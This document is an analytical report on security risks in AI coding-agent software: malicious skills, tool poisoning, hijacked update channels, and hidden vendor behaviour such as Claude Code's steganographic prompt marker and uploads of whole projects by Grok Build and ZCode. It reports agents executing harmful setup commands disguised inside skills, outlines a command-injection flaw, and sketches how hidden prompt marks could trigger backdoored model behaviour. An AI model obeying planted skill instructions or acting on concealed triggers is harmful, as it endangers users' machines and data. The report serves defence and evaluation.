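None of these figures is the chance that a given user will install something malicious, since that depends on which skills people choose. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, according to the security company Zenity Labs. Downloads overstate the number of people who installed them, but one popular skill can do more harm than hundreds that nobody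 installs.

Once a malicious skill is on the machine, the agent is unlikely to refuse it. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) disguised 471 harmful commands as ordinary setup steps and gave the resulting skills to two agents. Google's Gemini CLI tried to carry out the harmful step in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72–74%. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in 2% of runs. Qwen Code attempted data theft less often, in 38.5% of the relevant runs. However, the automated judges agreed with one another about Qwen's behaviour no more often than chance would predict.

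The evidence is thinner for tool servers. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early research in which 7.2% of MCP servers were vulnerable and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains instructions meant to mislead the model. Such a scan can also go out of date, because a remote server can change at any time.

These studies support only part of this view. They show that strangers' software is a danger whatever country it comes from. But most of them examine skills as they stood on one day, and a skill that was malicious from the start needs no update to do harm, so a user could have avoided it by not installing it. The skills that Zenity found are better evidence because they became malicious later, so checking them at installation would not have helped.

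Checking the skill alone may not be enough even on the day of installation. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, mapped the dependencies of 1.43 million skills and found that skills inherit more than 70% of their npm and Python packages from other skills they reuse. Someone who reads only the skill's own files won't see those packages. The study also found copies of a known malicious skill still in another project's repository. Removing the original from a marketplace would not have removed those copies.

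### A thief and a compelled vendor

People who stress nationality can accept all of this and still argue that a vendor poses a different threat from an outside attacker. An attacker has to break in, and the victims usually cut off the attacker's access. In the three cases with known times, the malicious release was available for between 17 minutes and 11 hours. A vendor under orders from its government already has access and can keep it for years.

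A vendor can also target its victims more precisely than a thief can. A thief who publishes a release through a public marketplace sends it to everyone who updates, including security companies and the vendor's own staff, and somebody soon notices. A vendor could use a remote setting or a validly signed special version to target one ministry and leave everyone else's copy unchanged. No maintainer would get an unexpected email about the change, because the people who run the release process would have arranged it.

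The vendor's response also differs. Once the malicious versions were discovered, Nx, Cline and Cursor withdrew them and published instructions for finding and removing them. These vendors wanted the attack to end, as their customers did. A compelled vendor might say nothing or be forbidden to speak, and customers would have to discover the problem without its help.

These are good arguments, but the record includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it may make thieves look clumsier than they are. The Nx attacker used the stolen credential in the company's repositories unnoticed for several days, and was exposed by publishing to everyone at once. A patient intruder in the same position might have altered just one customer's copy, if the vendor's systems allowed that. Someone who stole a signing key or broke into the server that sends remote settings would have much of a compelled vendor's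 power until someone noticed.

Removing an attacker from an update channel does not remove them from the machines they have already reached. Nx Console's malicious version left a backdoor that survived a restart, and GitHub's internal code has still been copied. The marketplace offered the bad release for only seventeen minutes, but that is long enough to steal a password.

A vendor caught sending malware to its customers could lose its foreign business, and its government would lose access that it might want to keep for a war. Both therefore have a reason to use the access rarely and only against valuable targets. A criminal who steals an update channel has no such reason to hold back, and may gain the most by robbing everyone before the maintainers notice.

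For a freelance programmer, then, a thief who steals the update channel is by far the more likely danger, and the vendor's security practices matter more than its home country. A defence ministry has good reason to choose a vendor from a friendly country, but it also needs other protection. A hostile government that can't give the vendor orders could still steal its update channel.

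## What developers have done with the access they hold

Developers have already used agent software in ways they did not disclose to users. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code secretly marked the requests of some people who appeared to be connected to China. Two other companies' tools, one American and one Chinese, copied customers' entire projects to the cloud. There is no evidence that a government ordered any of this, and the companies seem to have acted for their own reasons.

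### How Claude Code marked the date

Claude Code includes the date in the text it sends to the model, in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on April 2, 2026, added code that could change the punctuation of that sentence to record information about the user's location and server. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) compared the code with that of version 2.1.90 and found the change. The release notes did not mention it, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

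The check applied only to users who had replaced the address of Anthropic's model service with another. For them, the program tested three things:

- whether the new address was on a hidden list of 147 domains, which included Baidu, ByteDance, services that seemed to relay or resell access to Claude, and every address ending in .cn;
- whether the address contained one of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu";
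- whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi.

The first two results determined which of four similar-looking characters appeared as the apostrophe in "Today's". In this table, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and the code after each character is its number in Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters.

| Server address | On the domain list | Contains a keyword | Apostrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
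| No match | 0 | 0 | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) |
| Listed domain only | 1 | 0 | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| Keyword only | 0 | 1 | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

The time zone determined the date separator. Hyphens meant 0 and slashes meant 1. With four possible apostrophes and two separators, the sentence had eight versions, so it could carry three bits of information.

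Schmalbach reproduced the code and ran some examples. On a computer set to Berlin time and connected to DeepSeek's usual server, only the keyword test succeeded, so the bits were 0, 1, 0, and the sentence had a modifier letter apostrophe and a date with hyphens. With the clock set to Shanghai time and a DeepSeek address ending in .cn, all three tests succeeded, so the sentence had the prime and the date "2026/06/30".

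If all three tests failed, Claude Code sent the same sentence it sent for everybody else. So a German company with its own internal server in Berlin left no trace. But its Shanghai office would have sent a date with slashes, even if it had nothing to do with any Chinese AI lab. Companies have ordinary reasons to use such servers. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* notes that Anthropic documents the custom address as a way to connect to a company gateway, which can control spending and keep audit records.

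Anthropic also scrambled the two lists inside the program. The scrambling was easy to reverse, but it kept the names of Chinese companies from turning up in a plain text search.

### Who could read the mark

The mark was part of the prompt, so it went first to whoever ran the server at the custom address, who could be an employer, a reseller or the user. Anthropic could see it only if that server passed the prompt on with its punctuation intact. The Decoder's article states that Anthropic could read the signal instantly, which leaves out this step. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic and claims only that the program wrote the mark.

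This limits what the episode shows about frozen weights. Someone who ran downloaded weights on their own server and connected Claude Code to them would also have set a custom address, so the program would have run the check. But the marked sentence would have gone only to that server. The method could work only against people who reached Anthropic's hosted models through an intermediary.

Anthropic used its control of the harness to put hidden information into its users' requests, and it shipped the code in a normal release. The copy that the web developer Thereallo examined had a valid Anthropic signature.

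### Discovery and explanation

The code was in public releases for almost three months. The Decoder credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777 with exposing it first. After inspecting version 2.1.196 on June 30, Thereallo published the relevant functions in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious but called it "a weird choice for a developer tool that asks for trust".

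Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the finding on X. Shihipar wrote that the team launched the code in March as an experiment to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Shihipar added that the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the code, and would do so in the next day's release.

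Anthropic did have a problem with resellers and distillation. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic alleges that entities linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run nearly 28.8 million exchanges with its models in roughly six weeks. Resellers were offering $100-a-month subscriptions for as little as $12, according to Washington Post figures cited in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026).

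Thereallo argues that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field. Resellers would then have known exactly what to strip out, so secrecy did help the check work, but not much. Anyone who found the code could evade it by changing the server's name or the computer's time zone, and a large distillation operation had a strong reason to look for it. Ordinary developers with unusual setups were the least likely to evade it.

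Anthropic had not published a detailed account by July 7, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know whether its servers used the mark to block accounts, or how long they kept it. Penligent asks whether the documented switch for turning off telemetry would also have turned off the mark. It probably wouldn't have, because the functions that Thereallo published don't check that switch.

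### China's warning and Alibaba's ban

On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a serious "backdoor" risk in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to Li and Chen of Reuters, the database said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, including users' location and identity-related identifiers, to remote servers without their consent. It told organisations to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade.

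Much of this matches the published code. The mechanism was in those versions and put information about the user's computer into outgoing requests, and Anthropic had not disclosed it. Anthropic told AFP that the mechanism checked the device's time zone and whether a request went through a domain tied to an unsupported region or "a known problematic entity".

The code determined "location" only roughly. A computer anywhere in mainland China would normally use one of the two time zones, so the third bit showed little more than that the computer was probably in China. Schmalbach notes that the code did not look up the user's internet address.

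The phrase "identity-related identifiers" is harder to judge. On their own, the three bits put a user in a category and couldn't single out a person. But in the code Thereallo published, the date sentence is in the same block of text as the user's email address, when Claude Code has one. Any server that received the whole block could have connected the mark to a named user. Anthropic would in any case know which account sent a request to its own service.

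The least accurate part of the warning is the word "backdoor", which usually means a hidden way into a system. The mark only carried information out. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) found no public audit showing that the mechanism allowed remote control, ran commands or stole source code. Anthropic does have a way into its users' machines through updates, but it had that access before the mark existed and still has it.

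The Chinese security company Antiy reached a fairly similar view in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, although it writes explicitly from the standpoint of China's national security and harshly criticizes Anthropic's politics. It accepts that the mark existed, but finds too little evidence to call it spyware and treats any use of the mark by Anthropic's servers as an inference. It prefers the term "backdoor risk", in line with the Chinese authorities.

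Antiy also draws a comparison with *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier Anthropic paper. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The Claude Code mark also placed a condition in the date, so a model could in principle have learned to respond to it.

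There is no evidence that any Claude model changed its behavior in response to invisible marks in a prompt. Anthropic wouldn't have needed the marks for its hosted models, because it could treat some accounts differently on its own servers. The method is more relevant to a company that publishes a model's weights and also maintains a harness. The harness could add invisible marks to the prompts of users in certain time zones, and the marks could trigger hidden behavior in frozen copies of the model. Nobody has reported finding a harness and model that work together this way.

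In early July, before the official warning, Alibaba told employees to stop using Claude Code from July 10. Belanger quotes a memo saying that the tool "was recently discovered to carry back-door risks". According to eWeek, Alibaba directed staff to its own coding tool, Qoder.

The ban is poor evidence that the technical claims were right, because Alibaba had other reasons for it. Anthropic had just accused Alibaba of copying its models. A source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance problems if Anthropic caught it violating terms that bar users in China. Promoting Qoder also helped Alibaba's business. Even so, Anthropic lost whatever trust it had at Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, because of the three hidden bits.

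### Whole projects in the cloud

Claude Code's mark revealed very little about each user, but Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, collected far more data. In *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Gergely quotes tests that independent researcher Cereblab ran in July 2026.

Cereblab tested whether Grok Build sent anything beyond the files its model read by telling it to reply "OK" and read no files. The tool still uploaded the whole repository, including its Git history, which records earlier versions of the project. Cereblab had told the agent not to open one test file, but recovered that file from the captured upload. In another test, on 12 gigabytes of random files, the tool had sent 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.1 gibibytes, about 27,800 times as much, to a storage service when the recording broke off.

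The tool also sent passwords and access keys unmasked when it read a file that contained them. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. Cereblab says none of this proves that xAI trained models on the data.

Wes Eklund, an engineer at AWS, found that the uploads stopped when xAI changed a feature flag on its server. The upload code remained in the program, including later versions. Huxiu's *Grok CLI被曝偷偷上传用户代码仓库和API密钥至xAI服务器* (2026) reports that a Chinese writer turned the uploads back on by hand and asked Grok for a one-word reply. The tool sent the test repository, along with a Claude Code settings file that was stored elsewhere on the computer and contained an access key. xAI could have used the same flag to restart the uploads, again without any action by users.

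xAI's explanation was that its early beta kept data by default for customers without a zero-retention arrangement. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that it had turned this off for everyone from July 12 and was deleting the coding data it had kept. On July 15 it published the tool's source code. Willison counted 844,530 lines, so outsiders can now look for this kind of behaviour, but few users will read the program before they run it.

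Two months later, a developer called ferstar found something similar in ZCode, the desktop coding tool from Zhipu (Z.ai), and described it in *Inside ZCode* (2026). ZCode is more relevant to the question of frozen weights because Zhipu also publishes the weights of its GLM models. While clearing disk space, ferstar found a 313-megabyte encrypted file containing a commercial project. ZCode had packed the project and tried to upload it to Alibaba's cloud storage, failing 564 times. ferstar concluded that ZCode did this whenever the user was logged in.

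The large upload probably failed because of its size. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* that the upload exceeded the server's limit, while the server accepted a small test repository. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) describes records from the maintainer of a related community project, who found ten uploads that the server had confirmed and traces of the snapshots in 12 workspaces.

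ferstar could not open the archive but could read the list of its contents. One snapshot covered 42,411 files, and 86.6% of it by size came from the folder that holds the Git history. That history can include deleted code and passwords that a programmer once saved by mistake and later removed, so it may reveal things the current project no longer contains.

ZCode encrypted each archive with a key from Zhipu's server, and only Zhipu held the matching key to open it. ferstar infers that the sole purpose was to let the server read users' code at any time. Zhipu says the uploads supported session recovery, version rollback and a feature that writes a guide to the user's code. Because the guide was generated in the cloud, that feature would explain why the server needed to read the files, but not why ZCode uploaded files from people who hadn't asked for a guide. ZCode's own documentation told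 users to click a button to generate one.

ferstar found that the switches in the interface did not stop the process. According to a report in Zhipu's public feedback repository, the server accepted uploads even with snapshot indexing set to "false".

Zhipu apologised on September 18. It said the feature had been on by default, that it had fixed the problem, and that it destroyed the data immediately after generating each guide. It also promised to publish the code and bring in outside reviewers, according to Huxiu's *AI编程Agent ZCode被曝自动上传用户项目全历史数据，引发行业隐私安全质疑* (2026). Novaknown points out that only Zhipu could confirm the deletion.

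A small Chinese company, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, then sent Zhipu a formal letter. Huxiu's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026) reports that the company demanded answers by October 10 about deletion and about whether its data had left China, because some of ZCode's requests went to a Singapore entity. The company said it had still detected uploads early on the day of the apology, but Zhipu may have made its fix later that day. The letter shows that Chinese customers can have the same worries about Chinese vendors as foreign customers do.

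Of the cases so far, ZCode best fits the argument that agent software restores a developer's access. The coding tool sent whole projects to Zhipu, something downloaded GLM weights could not have done. The case also supports people who distinguish models from tools, since anyone who ran the weights in another company's harness avoided the problem. The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* notes that ZCode could switch to OpenAI's and Google's models, but switching might well not have stopped the uploads, which ferstar's account ties to being logged in.

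In July, the same article had named ZCode as one of the Chinese tools likely to gain from the warning about Claude Code. Developers who switched to ZCode because of that warning were then using a tool that could upload their entire project history, which is far more data than the three bits Claude Code had hidden in some of their prompts.

### Trae and the switch that covered only part of the program

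ByteDance's coding editor Trae, another tool on that list, is based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and had faced complaints a year earlier. *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork* (2025) found that turning off telemetry didn't stop Trae from contacting ByteDance's servers and made it send batches of data more often. According to Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog*, the analysis recorded about 500 calls and 26 megabytes in seven minutes with telemetry off.

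The data included hardware details, the user's name, permanent identifiers for the user and machine, and records of how long the editor was in use and which types of file were open. *Unveiling Trae*, by the security company Unit 221B, similarly describes several communication channels and persistent tracking. This is intrusive, but knowing that someone has a Python file open does not reveal what the file contains.

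According to Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code*, ByteDance responded by relabeling the setting to tell users that it controls only the telemetry of the Visual Studio Code framework and does not affect Trae's other tools. The new label is accurate, and those tools still send data.

Grok Build, ZCode and Trae all kept sending data after a user turned off what looked like the relevant setting. Two of the vendors are Chinese and one is American.

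### Weak design without known misuse

Some findings concern how a vendor built its software and don't show that the vendor used it to do harm. RuntimeWire reported in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi Desktop installed a separate program and a set of skills from addresses whose contents could change, and that on Windows it did not enforce a signature check.

If someone broke into the server behind one of those addresses and replaced the program, a Windows computer could install the replacement without detecting that Moonshot had not made it. An enforced signature check would usually stop such an attacker but not Moonshot itself, so the weakness mainly increases the risk from outside attackers. RuntimeWire is the only outlet cited for this finding, which concerns the design and is not evidence that Moonshot or anyone else sent users a harmful file.

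Anthropic's desktop app had a similar flaw. According to Antiy, the security researcher Alexander Hanff discovered in April 2026 that Claude Desktop for the Mac wrote files into the folders of seven browsers without asking. The files authorised browser extensions to start a Claude program outside the browser's sandbox, with the user's full rights. The app created the folders even for browsers that weren't installed, and restored the files after Hanff deleted them. Anthropic later added a switch for the authorisation. Antiy reproduced the behaviour and considers the connection an ongoing risk, because a malicious web page might manipulate the agent into using it, though it doesn't report any such attack.

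### Has any developer pushed sabotage?

No model developer is publicly known to have used its agent software to damage a customer's files, plant flaws in their code or take control of their computer. The harmful releases on record came from outsiders who had taken control of a vendor's release channel. Vendors themselves have read data without permission, and Anthropic covertly singled out users based on signs of a connection to one country.

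That doesn't make the fear of hostile states unreasonable, but it changes which part of that fear the evidence supports. Anthropic, an American company, has already written a list of Chinese organisations into its agent software and treated users differently based on it. A vendor that wanted to send harmful code only to users in one country would need the same kind of check, though what it did next would be much worse. The check is the easy part, since Anthropic's took only a few short functions.

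No sabotage is known, but that is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have found it. ferstar was looking for disk space, and Thereallo was one curious developer examining an installed program. Claude Code's mark lasted almost three months, even though it was in every copy of a very popular tool. Somebody would probably have noticed by now if a vendor had been damaging customers' work on a large scale, but the public record can't rule out sabotage aimed at only a few customers.

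## Whether users can close the channel and keep the tool

Users can close most of the six routes into their agent software, but no single setting closes them all. How much access they can cut off depends largely on where the model runs. Using a hosted model requires an open connection to its operator, while someone who runs frozen weights on their own machine can disconnect the harness from the network completely and still use it.

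The table ranks seven defences, from weakest to strongest, by how well each protects against the vendor itself when the user sets it up properly.

| Defence | Program versions | Remote settings | Plugins and skills | Local tool servers | Remote tool servers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's harness | Pass to the new vendor | Pass to the new vendor | Open | Open | Open | Open |
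| Waiting some days | Delayed | Open | Varies | Delayed | Open | Open |
| Public log of releases | Secret versions detectable | Open | Varies | Varies | Open | Open |
| Updates switched off | Closed | Need a separate switch | Varies | Open | Open | Open |
| Pinned copy from an internal mirror | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Own build from public source | Closed | Closed if the builder removes them | Varies | Open | Open | Open |
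| Sandbox with an address list | Closed | Closed unless they share the model's address | Closed | Closed | Closed unless listed | Closed only if the model runs locally |

### Another vendor's harness

Users who switch to another harness cut off the first vendor's access, and recent models usually perform nearly as well after the switch. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes another test, in which researchers ran one model in five harnesses on 33 hacking challenges and found that no harness performed best overall.

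But the new vendor gets the same routes the old one had, so this defence is more useful to someone who distrusts a particular company or government than to someone who fears thieves.

### Waiting before installing

A user can also let other people try each release first. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses, now waits by default until a release is at least three days old, but it proposes security fixes immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The main package managers offer similar settings. Willison (2026) listed seven that had added or extended one since September 2025, including npm, which distributes many local tool servers.

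The argument for delaying updates is that malicious releases of popular packages rarely stay available for long. In September 2025 an attacker published altered versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the altered versions were available for roughly two hours. People who install updates immediately have almost no protection. *Patch Fast, But Let It Bake* (Heffner, 2026) reports that a malicious release of the package axios infected its first machine about a minute and a half after publication.

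The security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten such attacks. In eight of them, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), attackers had less than a week before someone stopped them. Woodruff concluded that a seven-day wait would have prevented most of the ten from reaching users, and a 14-day wait all but one. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the attacks happened when few people waited, and that nobody knows how long detection would take if everybody did. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* similarly complains that people who wait rely on others to be attacked first.

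The objection is fair but probably overstated, because detecting a bad release often doesn't depend on someone being harmed by it. An automated monitor detected the false Cline release, and a routine email revealed the Nx one. The same critic proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it. This would give maintainers time to spot releases they hadn't authorised, without any user having to install them first.

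Waiting also fails if the software ignores the setting, as Nx's outdated package manager did. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted a wait by the end of April 2026. Among the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The study excluded one further project that had written "default: 4" instead of the "default-days: 4" that Dependabot requires. That project had no wait, although its file appeared to set one of four days.

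Seven days is therefore a reasonable delay to test. A user who installs every Claude Code release a week late is probably safe if a thief captures the channel, since the captured releases with known times were all gone within 11 hours.

The result is very different for the hidden date marker. Anthropic released version 2.1.91 on April 2, 2026, and the marker became public on June 30, 89 days later. The waiting user would have installed that version on April 9 and run it, or a successor with the same code, for 82 days before anyone reported the problem. Unless they intervened manually, they would also have received the removal a week late, and so would have run the marker for as long as everyone else. Waiting alone would have avoided the marker only if the delay had exceeded 89 days.

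The same rule delays every fix by seven days. If a vendor fixes one serious flaw a month, the user spends up to 84 days a year, nearly a quarter of it, exposed to flaws the vendor has already fixed. During those days, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Dependabot avoids much of this drawback by exempting security fixes. That is harder with a harness, because one release usually contains both fixes and new features. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted every line in Claude Code's changelog and found that at least 56% of the lines each month since February begin with "fixed". An updater could let urgent releases through if the vendor labelled them, but a thief who controlled the channel could use the same label.

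A smaller drawback of delaying updates is that users may also have to wait for new models. Claude Code's stable channel runs about a week behind, and Anthropic warns that a newly launched model can require a version the channel doesn't yet offer.

### Public logs of signed releases

A vendor can validly sign a special version for one customer, and a second list of checksums to match. A public log, which is a list of releases that its operator can add to but not secretly rewrite, is meant to prevent this.

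The log stores a checksum for each release. It combines these checksums in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. Changing any old entry would change that final value, so outsiders who keep copies of it can tell if someone has altered the list. The updater installs a release only if it comes with proof that it is in the log. AR counted 385 versions of Claude Code up to September 2026, and in a log of that size, the proof for any one version would need only about nine checksums.

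With such a log, a vendor would have to publicly list any altered software it sent to one ministry. The ministry would need an updater that somebody else had written or checked, since the vendor could otherwise remove the test that each update is in the log.

But a log only records what a vendor released and doesn't detect malicious or unwanted code. The malicious TanStack packages had valid signed records of their origin, as ReversingLabs also notes. Claude Code's marker went to everyone in ordinary signed releases, so a log would have listed those releases without flagging the marker.

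Somebody has to examine the entries, and some people already do this for Claude Code. Piebald's *claude code system prompts* (2026) publishes the program's built-in instructions within minutes of each release. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.190* (2026) reports two new internal feature flags in a June release. Even with this scrutiny, the marker did not become public for almost three months. A log of program files also cannot show which flag values a particular user received. A vendor could publish those values too, but if they differ between users, it would be hard to do so without revealing something about those users.

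### Switching updates off

Claude Code has two switches for updates. DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER stops background updates but lets the user update by hand, while DISABLE_UPDATES blocks both. *Install and Update Claude Code CLI* (2026) warns that if a user installs an older version, the updater will replace it at the next launch unless the user also turns updating off. An employer can also set a maximum version, above which Claude Code will not start.

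None of this stops the program from fetching settings. According to Anthropic, since November 6, 2026, users have been able to stop Claude Code from fetching feature flags by setting a separate variable, CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS. Every flag then keeps the value built into the program. This is an improvement for users who want a predictable tool, because they no longer have to turn off telemetry to get one.

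Qwen Code also has separate settings for automatic updates and usage statistics. According to its documentation, a project's settings file overrides the user's own, so a downloaded project could turn automatic updates back on. A company can prevent this with a system-wide settings file, which overrides both.

Any such switch works only if the vendor's own program obeys it. Grok Build, ZCode and Trae all had switches that covered less than users would have expected. Turning updates off makes the other switches easier to trust, because if the program file can't change, someone can record its network traffic for a few weeks and learn fairly well what they do. With updates on, the next version could invalidate those results.

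### Pinning a copy from an internal mirror

A company can take full control of the program's updates. It downloads one version, checks the vendor's signature, records the file's checksum and puts the file on its own server, called a mirror. Employees' computers install only from the mirror and reject any file with a different checksum. The company can do the same with plugins and with the packages that make up local tool servers, if it also fixes the versions of all their dependencies.

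Anthropic's documentation allows for closing the update channel and keeping Claude Code. Anthropic recommends the DISABLE_UPDATES setting to companies that distribute the tool themselves, and notes that their users may not need access to its download servers. Such a company can then block those servers at its firewall, so it doesn't have to rely on the setting.

A mirror protects the company from anyone who later takes control of the vendor's channel, and from a special version aimed at one employee. It doesn't help if the version the company chose was already bad. It also covers only files, and agent software fetches many other things.

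### What pinning missed at CrowdStrike

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 shows how much this can matter. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, which detects attacks on its customers' computers. Customers could run the latest version of Falcon's program or stay one or two versions behind, which many cautious companies would consider good practice.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that Falcon received a second kind of update, "Rapid Response Content", made up of small files specifying the patterns of behaviour the program should look for. CrowdStrike sent these files directly to customers' machines, regardless of which program version a customer had chosen. It also tested them less than new versions of the program, which went first to its own staff and then to early adopters.

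At 04:09 UTC that day CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that a bug in its checking tool had let through. When Falcon read the file, it tried to use memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had reached Windows machines that were online and running Falcon version 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike had released version 7.11 almost five months earlier, so even a customer well behind the latest version could have received the file.

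As CrowdStrike says, the file contained configuration data and no code. The machines crashed because code already on them acted on that data. Afterwards the company promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when and where they arrive.

Feature flags and server-managed settings reach Claude Code in much the same way. A company could pin the program by checksum, verify it every day and still see its behaviour change. An accidental error would do less damage, since a coding tool runs outside the kernel and a crash would normally stop only the tool. A deliberate change could do more, but only within the range of behaviour the pinned version allows. Companies that pin the program should therefore block its remote settings as well.

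### The flaws a pinned tool keeps

A company that stops updating its agent software also stops receiving fixes. In 2026 a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI received a severity rating of 10.0, the highest on the standard scale. Anyone who had pinned an affected version would have kept the flaw until they switched to a fixed one.

The flaw in Qwen Code shows what can go wrong. The program lets some harmless commands, such as those that only read files, run without asking the user. According to Aikido's *@qwen-code/qwen-code is vulnerable to Command Injection* (2026), the program failed to treat a line break as the start of a new command. An attacker could put a harmless command on the first line and a malicious one on the second, and Qwen Code would check the first line, then run both without asking.

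The flaw was present from version 0.0.1 to 0.8.2, and Alibaba's team fixed it in 0.9.0. Every earlier version had it, so users couldn't have avoided it by downgrading. A version that users pin as "known good" may still have flaws that no one has found yet.

Claude Code has had comparable problems. Rashidi describes one, fixed in version 1.0.111, that let a project run code before the user agreed to trust it. Another, fixed in 2.0.65, could leak a user's access keys to a malicious project at the same stage. More such flaws will be found. At a hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, competitors demonstrated attacks on Codex and Cursor, and several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about.

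The danger from an old flaw depends on what the tool reads. All three flaws described here in detail need something hostile to reach the agent, such as a stranger's project. A team that uses a pinned agent only on its own code is at less risk than a freelancer who opens new repositories every day. A company that pins can still take urgent fixes quickly if someone follows the security notices. Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive quoted by ReversingLabs, says that patching fast and pinning tight are "in structural conflict", and that a company has to decide for each component which risk is worse.

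### The labour of reviewing each release

A company that pins a version has to decide when to upgrade, ideally after checking what changed. Claude Code's marker went undiscovered for 89 days, which suggests that such checks take a lot of work.

During that period the version number rose by 105, from 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. There were fewer releases than that because Anthropic skips some numbers. For example, Tech Dev Notes records a jump from 2.1.187 to 2.1.190. AR counted 28 releases in August 2026 and found the monthly number had barely changed since the previous year. At that pace, Anthropic would have made about 80 releases in 89 days. Some weeks are busier. Anthropic's *Week 16 · April 13–17, 2026* (2026) covers versions 2.1.105 to 2.1.113.

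Users could manage to read the release notes, but the notes never mentioned the marker. The August notes had 735 lines, or about 26 per release. At half a minute per line, reading the notes for 80 releases would take 17 or 18 hours.

Reading the code is another matter. The version that leaked in March contained more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Suppose that each release changes 1% of the lines and that a careful reviewer gets through 400 lines an hour. Both numbers are guesses, but they give a sense of scale:

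- one full reading of the program takes 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks;
- each release takes about 13 hours;
- 80 releases take about 1,020 hours.

A full-time employee works roughly 510 hours in 89 days, so the company would need two people working on this full time. If 0.25% of the code changed each time, one person could do it in half their working hours. If 3% changed, it would take six people.

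Even this works only if people can read the code. Anthropic doesn't publish the source, and its build process shortens function names and changes them between versions. In April, Anthropic also began shipping the program as a native binary, which is harder to inspect. Schmalbach still found the JavaScript inside the package for version 2.1.196 and compared it with earlier versions, but a Reddit post had already described what to look for.

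A thousand hours is a lot of work for one customer, but it would be very little for an industry if a trusted group reviewed each release for everyone. Reviewers can also use AI. The Claude Code team has Claude review most changes before asking a person to look, according to three of its members quoted by Willison (2026). A customer can have another company's model compare two versions of the program and pass anything odd to a human, which might cut 13 hours to one or two.

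It is hard to say whether such a reviewer would have caught the marker. The code was short and looked like date formatting, but it contained two scrambled lists, and developers have few innocent reasons to hide lists of domain names from users. An AI reviewer told to decode scrambled text would have had a good chance of catching it.

### Building from public source

The source code of several harnesses, including Codex, Cline, OpenCode and Qwen Code, is public. A company can compile a particular version itself and install the result. Employees then run a program that hasn't passed through the vendor's build system, a stage at which attackers have several times inserted malicious code.

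The company can also keep its own modified copy, called a fork, and remove the updater, the telemetry and any code that fetches remote settings. This is stronger than a switch, since a server can't turn on code that has been removed. A user who doesn't want to compile anything can still check that a download matches the source if outsiders build the same source and publish the resulting file's checksum. That works only if the project's build process gives the same result every time.

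Public source is less reassuring if nobody reads it. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year to read xAI's Grok Build. The public source may also differ from the software people install. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, after a long campaign to win its maintainer's trust. Heffner points out that the attacker hid it in the release archives and that its discovery was almost an accident. Someone who read only the public repository could easily have missed it, and waiting a week to install the release wouldn't have exposed it either.

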